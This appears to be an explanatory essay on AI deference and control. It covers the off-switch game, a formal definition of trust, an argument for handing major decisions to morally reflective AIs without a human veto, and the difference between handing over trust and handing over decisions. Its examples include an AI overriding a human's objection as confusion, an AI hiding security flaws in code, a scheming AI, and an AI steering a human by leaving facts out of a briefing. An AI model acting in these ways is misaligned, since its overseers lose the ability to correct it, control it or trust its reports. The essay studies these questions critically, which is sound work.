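Suppose the flood AI has watched the human for years and is now certain that they value a dry house with a flooded farm at 98, when the real figure is 30. If the human tries to stop the AI from opening the gate, it will conclude that they are confused about their own interests. The AI may have predicted the objection, in which case hearing it won't change its estimate.

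Making the AI permanently uncertain isn't enough to solve this. An assistant might think a hotel is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to the traveller, but expect the traveller to give the same answer in both cases. It would then gain nothing by asking, even though it is very unsure about the hotel's value.

Neth grants that an AI with reasonable initial beliefs may be right to act without asking. But he says the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human values correctly. He objects that if the AI's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about those values, designers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which may be just as hard. One wrong decision not to ask could be disastrous if the act is irreversible. To illustrate this, he borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

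The incentive also depends on the assumptions of Good's theorem. An AI that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes could rationally avoid information because the information might be misleading. So could an AI that wasn't certain it would revise its beliefs by conditionalization. Neth thinks an advanced AI would probably have such doubts, since exact conditionalization can take an impractical amount of computation and any physical system can malfunction. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that AI systems will defer, though this doesn't mean they will usually refuse.

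The off-switch game is attractive because the AI doesn't need to know the human's utility function in advance. But the AI must consider the right function possible, which it can't do if its ontology has no counterpart for something the human values. The human must also understand a proposal well enough to reject it when it is bad.

### Trust as not wanting to change the AI

A human who has delegated a decision may still want to modify the AI. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Whether the human trusts the AI in this sense depends on which modifications are available.

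This is a more demanding standard than being willing to delegate. In the variant of the flood example with forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the human does better delegating to an AI that values evacuating at 75 than deciding alone. But they would do slightly better still if they could change the 75 to 80, so they don't trust the AI in this sense.

Demski and colleagues want to apply the definition in both directions. A human who trusts an AI would have no reason to wish its designers had built it differently, and an AI that trusts humans would not want to manipulate them or interfere when they try to shut it down.

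However, their theorems cover only an agent's trust in its own choices. The agent follows updateless decision theory, which means it does what it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. The simplest theorem assumes that the agent chooses its responses to every possible observation at once, and that results depend only on its behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. The agent then can't gain by modifying itself, because it could get the same results by choosing the modified behaviour directly.

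Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because such an agent never has to rely on a choice it can't foresee. Another of their theorems covers an agent that makes each choice separately and knows only that its other choices will follow the same decision rule. The proof allows modifications that change just one choice. It also assumes the agent expects its unknown choice to be at least as good as the best one it could name now. Demski and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

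A human who could make the same assumption about an AI would have no reason to overrule or modify it. But the human needs to find out whether the AI's unknown choices will be good by the human's standards. The theorems don't help with this, because they use one probability function and one utility function throughout. They show how trust might work once two agents share both a utility function and an ontology, and Demski and colleagues acknowledge that such results are far from practical advice.

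### Handing most decisions to AI systems that reflect

Some people think humans should eventually hand over most important decisions to AI, without insisting that it share their present values. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle crises that develop too quickly for humans. The pseudonymous author wants these systems to study moral arguments and change their values in response, because every past society made terrible moral mistakes and an AI that faithfully copied today's values would probably preserve some of our own mistakes.

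The essay sets demanding conditions for a handover. There should first be strong evidence that the AI isn't hiding other goals, is good at philosophy, and won't make its current values permanent. It should have stable preferences, which today's systems lack, according to the essay. It should also have shown good judgement in less important roles, such as running a company. Before the handover, people should spend a period making major decisions in consultation with it.

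Critics worry that a handover would take away people's say in their own future, and that the AI might reach conclusions they find repellent. Bentham's Bulldog answers that most future minds may be digital, so keeping all power in human hands could exclude far more beings than a handover would. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Even without a handover, human values will change greatly over long periods unless someone fixes them permanently, which would be worse. It would be better for careful reflection to guide the change.

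This last argument works only if people can recognise careful reflection. The essay suggests surveying philosophers and designing tests of philosophical ability, but people can agree that an argument is skilful and still disagree about whether its conclusion is right. If the AI used moral concepts that nobody else understood, its reasoning would be even harder to judge. The proposal therefore replaces the requirement of a shared utility function with a requirement that people agree on what counts as good moral reasoning.

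The author guesses that a future without a handover would have less than 1% of the value of the best possible one. This doesn't settle the matter either, because if so much is at stake, the wrong kind of AI could also do enormous damage. The author accepts this point by making alignment a condition.

People could let the AI decide but keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, and adds that people would be most likely to veto the moral corrections they most needed. The comparison is fair if the AI and the human share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, as Carlsen and the beginner do.

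The case for deferring is less convincing when the human and the AI may have different goals. Suppose the AI wants to open a gate and says that the water will harm nobody. Opening the gate is worth 99 to the human if that is true in their sense of "harm", but only 30 if the AI doesn't count a flooded farm as harm. The human can get 92 without opening the gate by using the AI's forecast. They should therefore approve the plan only if they are at least 90% sure that the AI means the same thing by "harm" as they do, however good its engineering is.

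### Handing over trust

Keeping a veto may not keep people in control. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay posted for comment, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. In its terms, people hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm if the systems chose to. They hand over decisions when AI systems decide for themselves, or when people nominally decide but in practice approve whatever the AI recommends.

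Someone can hand over trust without handing over decisions, and vice versa. A programmer who lets an AI write most of their code may still make every design decision, but they have handed over trust if the AI could hide security flaws they would never find. In the essay's comparison, someone who hands over decisions is like a child king who relies on a vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

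Handing over trust requires confidence that an AI won't turn against people, while handing over decisions also requires its values to be close enough to theirs. The essay gives the example of a charity choosing a chief executive who would never lie to the board and would leave if dismissed. The board might still reject this candidate for wanting to take the charity in a different direction. In the flood example, an AI could be completely honest, obey every order and still value evacuating at 96. The human could safely ask it for forecasts but shouldn't let it choose.

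The essay predicts that companies and governments will trust AI systems too early, while the risks are still high, and hand over decisions too late, keeping humans involved after they have stopped being useful. It makes this prediction without confidence, and says that a long period of trusting AI systems without letting them decide might be sensible.

One commenter objects that handing over trust is too vague to pin to a particular moment. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, but nobody would normally say that the shareholders had handed them their trust. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether power lies with one AI or with several that compete. Another commenter thinks it could make sense to give up control even if there were a serious chance that the AI was scheming, because the alternatives might be worse. But this commenter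 thinks handing over decisions completely would require more: an AI that is wise about questions whose answers are very hard to check, and that is really trying to do what people want on those questions.

A third commenter asks whether a president who makes every decision personally, but gets every briefing and analysis from an AI, has really kept control. The human beside the river could be in the same position. They may insist on choosing between staying and evacuating, but the AI supplies the probability of a flood, decides whether to mention the council's record on displacement, and describes what would happen if the dam burst. An AI trying to get the human to evacuate could omit that record, and the human would then evacuate on most of the nights when they would have stayed if they had known about it.
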